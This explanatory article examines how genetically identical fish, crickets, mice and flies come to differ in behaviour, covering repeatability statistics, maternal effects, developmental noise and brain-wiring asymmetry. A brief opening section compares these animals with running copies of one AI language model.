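# Behavioural individuality in genetically identical organisms, and what it says about copies of one AI model

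## Clones, model copies and how individuality is measured

Behavioural individuality means differences in behaviour between individuals that persist across repeated measurements. For example, one mouse might explore an unfamiliar box more than its cage-mates do, and still do so a month later. Biologists have usually attributed such differences to genes and surroundings. They can test this explanation by raising genetically identical animals in the same conditions and checking whether they behave alike.

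Genetically identical animals raised in near-identical conditions often behave differently. In *Behavioural individuality in clonal fish arises despite near-identical rearing conditions*, Bierbach, Laskowski and Wolf (2017) put fish of a clonal species into matching compartments straight after birth. Seven weeks later, lasting differences between individuals accounted for roughly 30 per cent of the variation in how far the fish swam.

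A company with a successful artificial intelligence (AI) chatbot runs many copies of one trained model at once, and anyone who tests the model sees only some of them, for a limited time. If fish with the same genes and the same tank grow up different, does examining one copy of a model tell us how the rest will behave? The answer depends on what "identical" means in each case and on how we tell lasting differences from passing ones.

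### How identical are identical animals?

Organisms with the same genome are called clonal or isogenic, and biologists get them from three places.

The Amazon molly, the fish in the experiment above, is an all-female species that clones itself. It descends from a single natural cross between two other molly species. A female needs sperm from a male of one of the parent species to start her eggs developing, but the male contributes no genes, so the young carry their mother's genome. Bierbach and colleagues took all the mothers in their experiment from one brood of a strain that occasional genetic sampling had confirmed to be clonal.

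In species that don't clone themselves, breeders can produce nearly identical animals by mating brothers with sisters for many generations. Gene variants drop out of the line by chance until nearly every animal carries the same version of nearly every gene. In *Genetic and environmental sources of behavioural individuality*, Sweep, Royauté and Dochtermann (2026) studied banded crickets whose ancestors had gone through 23 generations of such matings, followed by about 50 generations of random mating within each line. They put relatedness within a line at between 0.995 and 1, where 1 is a perfect match. Most laboratory mice also come from inbred strains, but even these mice may differ in their minisatellites, which are short stretches of repeated DNA whose number of repeats varies widely. *Structured evaluation of rodent behavioral tests used in drug discovery research* warns that such differences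 could affect behaviour.

Identical twins start as one fertilised egg, but mutations that happen around or after the split can belong to one twin only. *Genome Sequencing and Transcriptome Profiling in Twins Discordant for Mayer-Rokitansky-Küster-Hauser Syndrome* reports that Jonsson and colleagues studied 381 pairs and two sets of triplets and estimated that twins differ on average by about 5.2 early mutations. The number ranged from none in some pairs to more than 100 in others. *Functional landscape of genome-wide postzygotic somatic mutations between monozygotic twins* found that, in 30 healthy Japanese pairs, such mutations were more common in the parts of the genome that do not code for proteins. One mutation can matter a great deal to the person who has it, but five changes in a genome of some three billion letters are a poor explanation for differences that run through a whole population.

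### What a copy of a model is

A language model, the kind of AI behind a chatbot, consists mostly of a very large set of numbers called weights, which determine how the model responds to any input. Training adjusts the weights step by step until the model's output is close to what its makers want. Weights that do not change in use are called frozen. A copy is one running instance of the model. Because the weights are a computer file, a second copy has the same numbers as the first, with no differences like the five stray mutations between a pair of twins.

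Besides its weights, a copy has a context, which is all the text that precedes its next output. This includes the user's messages, the copy's own earlier replies and often instructions from the business that runs the product. Those instructions may contain a persona prompt, a fixed description of a character for the copy to play. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which sets out how the company wants its Claude models to behave, gives the example of a business that presents Claude to customers as "Aria from TechCorp". In another of its examples, a few words of context change how Claude should respond. Claude should explain to a user how to whittle a knife, but should refuse if the user adds that the knife is for killing their sister.

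Each copy ordinarily has its own context. *Thoughts on Claude’s Constitution* (2026), a commentary on Anthropic's document, notes that instances do not share memory and that many exist only briefly, to do one subtask. Some systems add persistent memory, which consists of notes or records stored outside the weights and later put back into a copy's context. An event on Monday can then affect what a copy does on Friday without any change to the weights.

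The last factor is sampling. For each next word or word fragment, the model computes a probability for every candidate, and the software picks one at random according to those probabilities. If the model gives "yes" a probability of 80 per cent and "no" 20 per cent after some question, then of a hundred copies asked that question in the same fresh context, about eighty will answer yes and twenty no. Those twenty are no more inclined to say no than the others, and if they are started afresh and asked again, about sixteen of them will answer yes.

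Anthropic relies on a similar idea when it asks Claude to imagine 1,000 different users sending the same message. Because so many people write to Claude, Anthropic describes its decisions about how to respond as "more like policies than individual choices". The idea works well for copies with the same context. It is less clear what to expect from copies that have accumulated different contexts and notes, and for those we need a way to measure whether their differences last.

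### Repeatability

Biologists use a number called repeatability, or R. It is the share of all variation in a behaviour that is due to lasting differences between individuals:

R = V_I / (V_I + V_W)

V_I, the among-individual variance, measures how much individuals' averages differ. V_W, the within-individual variance, measures how much one individual varies from one measurement to the next. R ranges from 0 to 1.

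An invented example shows why both are needed. In two groups of four fish, each fish swims in a test tank three times, and the table gives the distances in metres. Both groups have the same twelve distances, but they are divided differently among the fish.

| Fish | Restless group: three trials | Average | Steady group: three trials | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3, 16, 8 | 9 | 3, 2, 4 | 3 |
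| B | 10, 2, 15 | 9 | 6, 8, 7 | 7 |
| C | 7, 14, 6 | 9 | 12, 11, 10 | 11 |
| D | 12, 4, 11 | 9 | 14, 16, 15 | 15 |

In the first trial of the restless group, fish A swam 3 metres and fish D swam 12, so someone who watched only that trial might well have called A shy and D bold. In the second trial, A swam 16 metres and D swam 4. The distances vary a lot, but the group shows no individuality because the differences between fish don't persist across trials.

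V_W is the average variance within individual fish. Each fish's variance is the sum of the squared deviations of its three distances from their mean, divided by two (one less than the number of trials). The restless fish have variances of 43, 43, 19 and 19, so their V_W is 31. Each steady fish has a variance of 1.

V_I is the variance of the four averages minus the part due to chance. In the steady group the averages are 3, 7, 11 and 15, and their variance is 26.7. The chance part arises because averages of only three trials would differ somewhat even among fish with no lasting differences. It is about V_W divided by the number of trials, here 0.3, so V_I is 26.3 and R is 26.3 / 27.3, or 0.96. In the restless group the averages are all the same, so the subtraction gives a negative number, which counts as zero, and R is 0.

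Real animals fall in between: Sweep and colleagues cite an average R of 0.37 from a meta-analysis of behavioural studies. *Active crocodiles are less sociable*, a ten-year study of 118 estuarine crocodiles, reports 0.37 for daily activity and 0.13 for sociability. An R of 0.37 means that nearly two thirds of the variation is within individuals, so one observation of a crocodile is a weak guide even to that animal's usual behaviour.

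Inbred mice can reach similar values. *Lifetime development of behavioural phenotype in the house mouse (Mus musculus)* describes 40 females of one strain that were tested in an open arena at 85 and 120 days old, with everything from bedding to the order of testing held constant. The distances they ran at the two ages were correlated, with an R² of 0.13. The correlation itself, about 0.36, is more comparable to repeatability (R) than R² is.

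R is a ratio, so it can be high because individuals differ greatly from each other or merely because each one varies little from trial to trial. Sweep and colleagues criticise research on clones that reports R without the variances behind it. R also depends on the time between measurements. A fish with a mild infection may be sluggish in every trial of one week and lively a month later. If all the trials fall in that week, the effect of the infection looks like individuality.

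### What the standard model predicts for clones

Sweep and colleagues give the name "standard model" to the usual account of where V_I comes from. It has two sources: genetic variance, V_G, and the variance due to lasting (in the jargon, permanent) environmental effects, V_PE. Written out in full:

R = (V_G + V_PE) / (V_G + V_PE + V_TE + V_e)

V_W is the sum of V_TE, which is variation in an individual's response to passing circumstances such as a noise or a missed meal, and V_e, which is measurement error. V_PE is variation caused by any effect of an animal's surroundings that lasts at least as long as the measurements do. It includes maternal effects, which are a mother's influences on her offspring other than the genes she passes on, such as how well she provisions her eggs.

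Suppose an imaginary population has a total variance of 100, with 20 from genes (V_G), 17 from lasting environmental effects (V_PE) and 63 from variation within individuals. R is then (20 + 17)/100, or 0.37, the same as in the meta-analysis. If the animals were clones, V_G would be 0 and R would fall to 17/80, or 0.21. R would stay above 0 because clones with different upbringings can still differ in lasting ways. If the clones were also raised in matched conditions, V_PE would shrink towards 0 and R should be close to 0, however much each animal's behaviour varied from day to day.

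The mollies' R of roughly 0.3 is far from this precise prediction. It is about what one would expect from ordinary animals with different genes and histories.

### Chance as a third source

The proposed missing source is developmental noise, meaning chance events in the growth of a body or brain that neither genes nor any known feature of the environment determines. Jenkins (2024) explains in *How do stochastic processes and genetic threshold effects explain incomplete penetrance* that most genes are present in only two copies per cell, and that cells read them in irregular bursts. With so few molecules, two cells with the same DNA can end up with different amounts of the same protein. If such a difference arises early and later growth builds on it, it may last for life. V_I would then have a third term, and R could be well above 0 in perfectly matched clones.

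In 1920 the American geneticist Sewall Wright investigated why guinea pigs differ in their patches of white and coloured fur, as Davey Smith (2011) recounts in *Epidemiology, epigenetics and the ‘Gloomy Prospect’*. Littermates share nearly all environmental conditions, including the feed, the weather and the mother's health, but Wright found that these shared conditions mattered little. He attributed most of the non-genetic variation to irregularities in development, arising from "the intangible sort of causes to which the word chance is applied".

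At first he could not separate these causes from mistakes in grading the coats. In a later paper, he and his student Herman Chase graded the animals independently and found that error accounted for only a minor part of the variation. They attributed 40 per cent of the variance in random-bred guinea pigs to heredity and 52 per cent to factors that littermates do not share. In an inbred strain, heredity fell to 0 and the unshared factors rose to 89 per cent. The two results fit together well, because the unshared factors make up 87 per cent of the random-bred variance that is not due to heredity (52 of the remaining 60 per cent).

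Wright's "chance" was broader than noise inside cells, though. Jenkins notes that Wright had in mind things like an embryo's position in the womb and differences in its blood supply, which are actually small differences in environment.

Klaus Gärtner came to a similar view in 1990, after some twenty years of experiments with laboratory animals. Breeders had spent decades trying to make these animals uniform, but according to *Reduced levels of two modifiers of epigenetic gene silencing, Dnmt3a and Trim28*, neither inbreeding nor standard housing did much to narrow the range of traits such as body weight, and moving the animals into the wild did not widen it. *What makes each of us unique?* describes how Gärtner also made twins artificially, by splitting embryos at the eight-cell stage and placing the halves in different surrogate mothers. Genes and shared environment left between 70 and 80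 per cent of the variance in body weight unexplained, and he called this remainder the third component. Sweep and colleagues count him among those who wanted to discard the standard model.

That large figure is for body weight, and differences in rats' weight or guinea pigs' coat patterns don't prove anything about behaviour. Behaviour also changes by the hour, so only repeated measurement can show that a difference lasts, whereas a coat pattern is stable and needs to be observed only once.

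The larger difficulty is that Wright and Gärtner both inferred chance by elimination. They removed or accounted for the causes they could name and attributed the remaining variation to chance, so any cause they had not identified would have been counted as chance too. Bierbach and colleagues acknowledge this problem in their fish experiment. The compartments may have differed slightly in temperature, smell or where the food drifted, and a small early difference can grow: a fish that happens to find more food may explore more, and so find more again. They also could not control for epigenetic differences (differences in which genes are switched on), some of which may come from the mother. If unmeasured causes like these explain the variation, the standard model needs no third term, and V_PE was never as close to zero as the experimenters hoped.

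## Clonal fish and inbred crickets raised in matched conditions

The mollies in the 2017 study may have grown up with small, unmeasured differences in their surroundings, so biologists have since filmed clones from their first day of life, moved them between tanks and exposed them to predators. They have also tested inbred crickets, with rather different results.

### Mollies raised alone and in company

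Bierbach and colleagues asked whether isolated clones differ and whether living with other fish makes them differ more. Fish that live together compete and form hierarchies, so a slightly bolder fish may settle into a lasting role. Copying each other could instead make them more alike. Earlier experiments on inbred mice had kept the animals in groups, so nobody could tell how much the mice would have differed if kept alone.

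The researchers took twelve newborns from each of eight broods. A third of them went straight into single compartments, while the others lived in groups of four for either 7 or 28 days before dividers separated them. Because complete isolation makes some fish behave abnormally, the dividers were made of sponge, which let water through so the fish could smell their neighbours but not see them. At seven weeks, each fish swam alone in a round white tank for five minutes, on four occasions two days apart. The table gives the results, with variances calculated from the square root of the distance swum.

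| Time in company | Fish | Among-individual variance | Within-individual variance | R (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 31 | 19.4 | 39.4 | 0.35 (0.13 to 0.52) |
| 7 days | 31 | 18.0 | 30.9 | 0.35 (0.13 to 0.57) |
| 28 days | 32 | 11.4 | 26.2 | 0.29 (0.09 to 0.51) |

(The statistical model estimates each quantity separately, so R is not exactly the ratio of the variances beside it.)

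Company made no detectable difference to R, but the intervals, which show where the true values probably lie, are wide enough to be consistent with a moderate effect in either direction. If anything, the fish with the most company were the most alike.

Nine years later the team corrected the paper, after commenters on PubPeer, a website where scientists discuss published work, alerted them that the body sizes in the analysis belonged to the wrong fish. The error could have mattered a lot, because if small fish swim more than large ones and stay small throughout the experiment, a difference in size would look like a difference in character. With the correct sizes, Bierbach, Laskowski and Wolf (2026), in *Author Correction*, found that smaller fish were slightly more active, but substantial differences between individuals remained after they accounted for size.

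### Differences on the first day of life

In *The emergence and development of behavioral individuality in clonal fish*, Laskowski, Bierbach and colleagues (2022) investigated when behavioural differences between clonal fish begin. They moved mollies into separate compartments on the morning they were born and photographed them from above every three seconds, for 11 hours a day, over 70 days. They began with 40 fish and obtained complete records for 26, the offspring of eight mothers. The other records were incomplete because some fish died or escaped, two jumped into a neighbour's compartment, and some cameras failed.

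The fish already differed on day one. R was 0.65 (0.48 to 0.80) for swimming speed, from 11 hourly readings, and 0.80 for distance from the tank wall. The newborns' size did not explain the differences in speed.

Some of the early difference could have been temporary, for example if some fish were slow to recover from being netted. But fish that swam fast in their first week also tended to swim fast in their tenth, so at least part of the difference lasted. The gap between fast and slow fish also widened steadily over the ten weeks, as we would expect if early differences reinforce themselves.

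Mollies usually give birth around dawn, and the caretakers found and moved the newborns in the morning. That left only a few hours for different experiences to make the fish differ. Laskowski and colleagues conclude that influences before birth probably matter more than biologists had thought, but they acknowledge that something in those uncontrolled hours could have started the whole divergence.

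### Lasting differences in reproduction

Differences in swimming speed might not affect a fish's life, so Scherer, Ehlman and colleagues (2023), in *Reproductive individuality of clonal fish raised in near-identical environments*, followed 34 mollies for 280 days, counted the young in 152 broods and measured 2,522 of them. Some females consistently had larger young than others (R = 0.40), and some consistently had more young per brood (R = 0.18), which adds up over a lifetime even when the difference is small.

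Both figures fell sharply, to 0.13 and 0.08, once the researchers accounted for each female's size when she gave birth, the age at which she began to breed, who her mother was, and the trade-off between having many young and having large ones. Much of the consistency therefore came from a few other lasting differences, mainly in growth. Those differences were also linked to behaviour. Fish that spent more time feeding in their first four weeks grew larger, and larger fish had larger young. How actively a fish swam in those weeks was not linked to its later reproduction.

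This paper has also been corrected. In *Author Correction*, Scherer, Ehlman and colleagues (2026) disclosed that they had given the fish nine days of further behaviour tests between the early filming and the breeding phase, which the original paper did not mention. Every fish had the same tests, so the tests seem unlikely to have caused the differences.

### Growing up with the smell of a predator

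In *Born This Way*, Gallagher, Perkes and colleagues (2026) asked what happens to individuality when every fish faces the same danger. The clones might become more alike if there is only one safe way to behave near a predator, or less alike if some hide while others keep feeding. The researchers reasoned that the danger should have neither effect if individuality is settled before birth.

The researchers divided 107 newborns from 13 mothers, splitting each brood evenly between two sets of tanks with separate circulating water. A cichlid, a fish that mollies treat as a predator, lived in the reservoir of one set, so the young mollies there could smell but not see it. Twice a week, at random times, the researchers fed the cichlid an anaesthetised black molly, because damaged molly skin releases chemicals that alarm related fish. Cameras recorded every young fish once a second, for 12 hours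 a day, over its first 28 days. The researchers used the recordings to calculate swimming speed and refuge use, the share of time a fish spent near a standpipe in its tank.

The fish in the predator's water swam a little more slowly than the others (by 0.19 on the study's standardised scale) and spent more time near the refuge (by 0.24). Each condition had only one water system, so some other difference between the two systems could have contributed, but frightened fish would be expected to behave like this.

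Individuality, measured as among-individual variance, was about the same with and without the predator's smell for both behaviours. R started low in both groups and rose as the fish grew. For refuge use it passed 0.5 by the end of the four weeks, while for speed it stayed below 0.2 until after the third week. The only difference in variance was within individuals, as fish in the predator's water used the refuge less predictably.

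Scherer, Laskowski and colleagues (2024) got different results in an earlier experiment, reported in *Predator exposure early in life shapes behavioral development and individual variation*. They fed 47 young mollies from a food tablet clamped to a bottle of water, and for about half of the fish the bottle contained a live cichlid. The fish that fed beside a cichlid often differed less from one another than the rest did, most clearly in how long they fed. Among the fish without a predator, differences in feeding time grew over the four weeks but differences in activity shrank, so individual differences do not always grow over time, even in mollies.

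Gallagher and colleagues say their continuous recording is an advantage over studies that measure behaviour only at intervals. The threats were also quite different. A fish that sees a predator next to the food has few sensible options, and perhaps has more when the threat is a constant smell.

The most surprising result of the 2026 experiment concerns the mothers. The table divides the variation in each behaviour into three parts, averaged over the four weeks and both groups. The last row is the variation that the first two rows don't account for.

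| Source of variation | Swimming speed | Refuge use |
|---|---|---|
| Which mother a fish had | 66% | 2% |
| Lasting differences between fish with the same mother | 6% | 27% |
| Variation within each fish | 28% | 71% |

The mothers were all clones of one another and had grown up in similar conditions without predators. Yet the identity of a fish's mother explained about two thirds of the variation in speed, with a wide interval of 37 to 89 per cent. The researchers had filmed the mothers for a week before breeding and found that a mother's own speed did not predict her offspring's.

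In many animals a maternal effect could come from care after birth. *Natural variations in maternal behavior shape anxiety and hippocampal neurogenesis in offspring* gives an example from inbred mice, where pups' behaviour varies with the care their mothers happen to give. Mollies do not look after their young, so the mouse result does little to explain a maternal effect in them. Gallagher and colleagues suggest that the molly mothers differed in what they put into their eggs, in their hormones or general condition, or in epigenetic marks that they passed on.

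### Why the molly studies disagree about mothers

The 2022 and 2026 experiments used the same species and much the same equipment, and Laskowski worked on both. In 2022 the fish differed strongly in speed on their first day, and the mother had no detectable effect. In 2026 the fish had low repeatability at first, and the mother had a very large effect. The two sets of results can't both be typical of young mollies, unless the methods account for the difference.

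Some of the conflict comes from how the researchers calculated R. V_I normally includes maternal effects, but Gallagher and colleagues gave mothers a separate term and left it out when they calculated R for each day. Using the percentages in the table, R for speed is 6 / (6 + 28), or about 0.18, without the maternal share, and (66 + 6) / 100, or 0.72, when that share is counted as part of V_I. The 0.72 is an average over four weeks, not a value for day one, but it is close to the 0.65 that Laskowski and colleagues reported.

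The 2022 fish may also have differed mainly by family without anyone noticing. The researchers did check for this, but the check was weak. They had about three fish per mother, against about eight in 2026, and they compared statistical models by a score for which lower is better. A model that gives each fish its own average already captures every difference between families, so adding mothers can hardly improve its score even if mothers matter a great deal. For day one, the score was 612 for a model with neither mothers nor individuals, 548 with only mothers and 335 with only individuals. Adding mothers to that last model left the score at 335. The mothers-only model would have scored a bit better than the model with neither even if mothers had no effect, because the averages of small families always include some individual differences. Still, these scores can't rule out a large maternal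 effect.

Gallagher and colleagues also think that their larger numbers of fish and mothers are a likely reason for the discrepancy. But their own figure may be too high. Each mother had her own breeding tank, and the broods arrived at different times of year, so anything else the fish in a brood shared, such as the water they were born into or how someone handled them that day, would count as an effect of the mother. The researchers adjusted for time of year when they analysed speed, but only by sorting dates into four clusters, and broods within a cluster could still differ. Refuge use needed no such adjustment and also showed almost no maternal effect, which is suggestive. Second broods from the same mothers, born in another season, would help separate the mother's effect from the batch's.

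Other experiments give little support for such a large effect on activity. In the 2024 predator experiment, Scherer and colleagues had about eight fish per brood, as in 2026, but differences between broods explained only 1 to 2 per cent of the variation in activity among the control fish and nothing detectable among the others. They did find in 2023 that a fish's mother affected its growth and reproduction, but they compared only three mothers. In inbred mice, according to *Nonshared environment*, environmental variation lies almost entirely within litters rather than between them, the reverse of the result for swimming speed. Mothers probably can affect their clonal offspring before birth, but the figure of two thirds needs to be replicated.

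The low R at the start of life has other possible causes. Laskowski and colleagues calculated their day-one figure from that day alone, so any difference between fish that lasted from morning to evening counted as individuality. Gallagher and colleagues fitted a line to each fish's behaviour over all 28 days. If a fish was unusually fast only on its first day, most of the extra speed counted as variation within individuals. That variation was much higher on day one than later, at least for speed.

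Tracking errors may also have contributed, because software has trouble following very small fish. Laskowski and colleagues checked and corrected every image from the first day by hand, some 13,200 per fish. In 2026 the newborns were tracked automatically, and any errors would have increased the variation within individuals and so lowered R.

The higher R is the relevant one for predicting how a particular fish will behave, since it doesn't matter for that purpose whether she is fast because of her mother or because of some accident in her own growth. Deciding whether chance in development makes clones different requires subtracting the mother's share, which leaves a very low R for swimming speed.

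### Inbred and outbred crickets

We can't measure how much individuality Amazon mollies would have if their genes differed, because there are no genetically varied Amazon mollies to compare the clones with. As the nearest available comparison, Bierbach and colleagues noted that their clones varied about as much as Atlantic mollies, one of the two parent species, had in a similar test. Crickets allow a direct comparison, because breeders can keep inbred and ordinary stocks of the same species.

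Sweep and colleagues compared 188 banded crickets from five inbred lines with 50 from an outbred line, whose ancestors came from California in 2014. All the crickets lived in the same room on the same diet. They put each cricket into an unfamiliar arena, 30 centimetres square, and measured how far it travelled in 220 seconds. They tested each cricket up to three times and analysed 611 trials.

| | Inbred | Outbred |
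|---|---|---|
| Among-individual variance (10,000 cm²) | 0.81 | 2.3 |
| Within-individual variance (10,000 cm²) | 4.6 | 3.4 |
| R (95% interval) | 0.15 (0 to 0.27) | 0.41 (0.22 to 0.59) |

The inbred crickets had about a third of the among-individual variance of the outbred ones. Their more erratic behaviour from trial to trial only partly explains their lower R. If their within-individual variance had matched that of the outbred crickets, R would still have been only 0.19. This is roughly what the standard model predicts.

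Among-individual variance was close to zero in three of the five inbred lines (A, F and G). In lines E and H it was about half that of the outbred crickets, although the estimates are uncertain enough that it could be zero there too. The pooled R of 0.15 is therefore an average over lines that may differ considerably in how much their individuals vary. It may also be somewhat too high, because the model that Sweep and colleagues describe for the pooled comparison has no term for line, so differences between line averages would count as differences between individuals.

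Sweep and colleagues consider three explanations for lines E and H. The simplest, in their view, is that crickets from elsewhere got in and bred with them, which would have restored some genetic variation. Some genomes may also produce more varied animals than others, as seems to happen in other species. Or the surroundings may have differed, because the researchers tested the lines one after another over almost a year. Line E was the only one they tested in winter, when heating dries the air. Dry air can't explain line H, though, because they tested it at the same time as line G, which showed almost no individuality.

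They give three caveats about the comparison as a whole:

- They had collected the data for other purposes, so the test was exploratory.
- The inbred and outbred lines came from different founding populations, which may have had different amounts of genetic variation to begin with.
- There were far fewer outbred crickets than inbred ones, though the authors argue that this would make a real difference harder to detect and not create a false one.

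The second caveat seems the most serious, because a single outbred line has to represent all ordinary crickets. Repeating the test with several outbred lines would show how typical this one is.

Inbred crickets lose most of their individuality, and Sweep and colleagues suggest that clonal fish may keep so much of theirs because clonal species are a special case. A mother whose young all have the same genes might do better if they behave differently, because some of them will then suit whatever conditions come along. Biologists call this bet-hedging. Sweep and colleagues concede that this explanation fits poorly with reports of similar variation in flies and mice, which are not clonal in nature.

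Mollies and crickets may also differ less than they seem to. With mothers removed, the 2026 mollies had an R for speed of about 0.18, and Gallagher and colleagues note that their values are closer to those of the inbred crickets than to those of earlier mollies. Refuge use doesn't fit this explanation, because its R was above 0.5 with mothers removed.

### No two tanks are identical

If an experimenter raises each fish in its own compartment, any lasting peculiarity of that compartment affects only that fish. For example, if one corner has a slightly stronger current, the fish there is exposed to it every day, and the current's effect counts towards V_I as if it were part of the fish. The crickets lived together in large containers, where such differences would tend to average out as the animals moved about. This might be one reason why three of the inbred lines showed so little individuality.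 The 2017 mollies that spent 28 days in a group also had the lowest among-individual variance in their experiment, as the objection would predict, but the intervals overlap too much for this to be more than a hint.

The objection is stronger for some experiments than for others. Laskowski and colleagues filmed each fish in its own tank, as did Gallagher and colleagues, so a stronger current in one tank could have directly changed the speed they measured. Bierbach and colleagues tested all their fish in one arena and changed the water after every trial, so a difference between home compartments could affect the results only if it had changed the fish in a way that lasted until the test.

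In 2023, Scherer and colleagues went furthest in controlling for the effects of tanks and mates. Each week they moved every breeding female to another tank at random and left the males in place. Each female lived in about 19 tanks and met about 22 males, yet the females still differed consistently in the young they produced. The peculiarities of a particular breeding tank or male can't explain those differences. But each female had spent her first 28 days in a single tank, and something that happened there could have had a lasting effect.

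Unintended differences in housing can leave such traces. *The rearing environment persistently modulates mouse phenotypes* describes inbred mice from one breeding cohort that grew up in five animal facilities and then moved to a single laboratory for testing. They still differed by facility in body weight, gut microbes and behaviour. The five facilities differed far more than neighbouring compartments with the same water do, so the result shows only that the objection could be right. Gärtner's housing experiments are evidence against it, but they mostly concerned traits such as body weight.

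On balance, differences between tanks are a poor explanation for the variation among breeding females, but a better one for some of the variation in swimming speed among fish filmed in their home tanks. Nobody has ruled out that tiny differences in early experience caused the fish to develop differently.

### Mothers, epigenetic marks, experience and noise

Maternal effects are the easiest cause to isolate. If siblings resemble each other more than they resemble other clones, the cause must be something they shared, either their mother or the conditions of the brood. But a mother can also affect her young unequally. Scherer and colleagues mention that eggs in one brood may receive different amounts of yolk, or that some embryos may start developing sooner than others. These differences arise within families, so they look exactly like developmental noise.

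Epigenetic marks differ from the other candidates because they may be how other causes have lasting effects. A mother's hormones, an accident in the embryo or an early meal could each switch a gene on or off and leave it that way. So if we found that two clones differ in their epigenetic marks, we would still not know what made them differ.

Experience and noise are harder to separate. Timing helps, since later experience can't explain a difference that exists at birth. That is why the R of 0.65 on day one seemed good evidence for causes before birth, and why the low early values from 2026 weaken the case. Gallagher and colleagues nevertheless conclude that individuality originates before birth, partly because growing up with a predator's smell did not change how much of it the fish showed. This argument is not very convincing, because all the fish in the predator's water experienced much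 the same smell, and a shared experience gives them no particular reason to become different from one another. Experiences that differ from fish to fish might still do so, and the experiment did not vary those.

The fish's maternal effect is better evidence for a cause before birth, but it also limits how much of the variation noise can explain. Lasting differences between fish with the same mother made up 6 per cent of the variation in speed and 27 per cent of the variation in refuge use. Those shares, averaged over the four weeks, are the most that noise in each fish's own development can explain, and they also include the effects of unequal eggs and experiences particular to each fish. Records of behaviour alone can't show how much is due to noise. To find out, biologists need to identify a physical difference that arose by chance during growth, such as one in brain wiring, and show that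 it predicts behaviour.

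## Brain wiring differences in genetically identical flies

Paris Brain Institute's *Emergence of behavioral individuality in the fly's brain* (2020) describes how Gerit Linneweber, Bassem Hassan and colleagues linked the path a fruit fly takes towards an object to the wiring of a small group of cells in its brain. When they changed the circuit, the path changed too.

### A walk between two stripes

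The researchers put each fly on a round platform surrounded by water, with a black stripe on either side. The fly can see both stripes but can't reach them, so it usually walks back and forth between them. Biologists call this test Buridan's paradigm, after a medieval puzzle about choosing between two equally good options. Some flies keep to a narrow, nearly straight path, while others meander. Some ignore the stripes entirely, according to *What makes us different*, the team's account for general readers in TheScienceBreaker.

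Linneweber and colleagues tested the same flies three times, on alternate days, and scored how far each one strayed from the narrowest possible path. The correlations between days were 0.74 to 0.77, about twice the average repeatability of 0.37 for animal behaviour. Four-week-old flies, near the end of their lives, were also very consistent.

Genes did not seem to explain the differences. Flies from two strains inbred for 20 generations varied at least as much as ordinary laboratory flies, whereas inbred crickets had lost most of their individuality. The fly and cricket comparisons are not quite equivalent, because the fly researchers compared the overall spread of scores, which includes variation within individuals. But they also retested flies from both inbred strains and found that individuals kept to their own paths.

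The team then tried to breed for the trait. From 47 males and 37 females, they selected and mated the three pairs with the narrowest paths and the three with the widest. The two sets of offspring had similar average scores, and each set varied as much as the original population. With so few pairs and only one generation, the experiment could easily have missed a weak genetic influence, but a strong one should have been visible.

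### Lopsided wiring and straight paths

The researchers suspected a group of cells called dorsal cluster neurons (DCNs), which connect the two sides of the fly's visual system. Each DCN sends a long fibre, or axon, to the opposite side of the brain. About three quarters of the axons end in an area called the lobula and the rest in another called the medulla.

Across 103 flies, the number of DCNs ranged from 22 to 68, and the number with axons in the medulla ranged from 6 to 23. Wiring in the medulla was fairly symmetrical in most flies and very lopsided in a few. The pattern does not change during adult life.

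Linneweber and colleagues had tested these 103 flies between the stripes before examining their brains. The more lopsided a fly's medulla wiring, the narrower its path. The correlation was about −0.67, so asymmetry accounted for about 45 per cent (0.67 squared) of the variation in path width. They found this by comparing 36 measures of behaviour with 37 of anatomy, making 1,332 pairs. Some of those pairs will correlate by chance, but with 103 flies, chance would rarely produce any correlation among them stronger than about 0.4.

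Earlier research may help explain why lopsided wiring makes for straighter walking. As a fly turns towards an object, the image moves from front to back across one eye and from back to front across the other. The research suggested that a fly can keep an object straight ahead more easily if its brain treats the two sides unequally.

A correlation doesn't show that the wiring causes the behaviour, so the team intervened in three ways:

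- They silenced the DCNs with a toxin. The flies strayed further from the direct path, and the correlation between wiring and path width disappeared (−0.002). If lopsided DCNs were only a sign of some other asymmetry that guided the fly, the correlation should have survived.
- They covered one eye. From 79 flies they picked the 20 with the widest paths, blocked one eye of each and tested them again, and the paths became narrower. Flies chosen for extreme scores tend to score closer to average on a second test anyway. But paths also narrowed across the whole group of 79, which that effect can't explain.
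- They made the DCN wiring itself lopsided. These flies walked a much narrower path than unaltered flies, as TheScienceBreaker reports.

Covering an eye shows only that unequal vision can straighten a fly's path. Altering the wiring provides better evidence because it creates the same kind of difference that arises naturally.

### How chance gets into the wiring

Differences between mothers or tanks complicate the fish experiments, but they are poor explanations for a difference between two sides of one fly's brain. Both sides have the same genome and grew from the same egg, at the same temperature and on the same food. A stressful environment might make development less precise and so produce more flies with lopsided brains, but there is no obvious way it could determine which axons go where.

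In *Sequential and independent probabilistic events regulate differential axon targeting during development*, Andriatsilavo, Barata and colleagues (2025) filmed DCN axons as they grew and found that an axon's destination depends on two separate events, both with unpredictable results.

The wiring differences start with a competition between neighbouring cells. Each cell has a receptor called Notch on its surface, and a protein called Delta on one cell switches on Notch in the next. A cell with active Notch makes less Delta. Suppose cell A happens to have slightly more Delta than cell B. A activates Notch in B, so B makes less Delta. B then activates Notch less in A, so A can make even more Delta. *Mutual inhibition among postmitotic neurons regulates robustness of brain wiring in Drosophila* explains that this process, called lateral inhibition, amplifies small differences until the cells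 fall into two distinct groups.

Cells with active Notch send their axons to the lobula. The other cells' axons extend and retract for a while before their destination is set. If stable microtubules, which are stiff protein rods, build up inside an axon, it settles in the medulla. Otherwise it withdraws and goes to the lobula. "We cannot predict in advance which cells it will be," Maheva Andriatsilavo says in Paris Brain Institute's *The stochastic aspect of brain development*.

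Suppose that each side of a fly's brain has 20 axons that each have an even chance of settling in the medulla. Each side will have ten medulla axons on average, but the two sides will differ by three or more in about 43 per cent of flies, even if all the flies have the same genes.

The "chance" events here may still have causes. Hiesinger and Hassan (2018) distinguish truly random processes, such as the roll of a fair die, from noisy ones, which are unpredictable but may be biased or depend on what happened before. Axon growth could well be noisy. The evidence is still better than Sewall Wright's inference by elimination, because Andriatsilavo and colleagues could watch the steps at which similar cells took different courses.

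### Flies that prefer left or right

Flies with the same genes also differ in which way they turn. In a Y-shaped maze, a fly chooses left or right at the centre hundreds of times an hour. Buchanan, Kain and de Bivort (2015) found in *Neuronal control of locomotor handedness in Drosophila* that some flies strongly favour one side, in inbred lines as well as in lines from the wild. A fly keeps its bias for life but does not pass it on to its offspring. The bias is also unrelated to other asymmetries in the fly's body.

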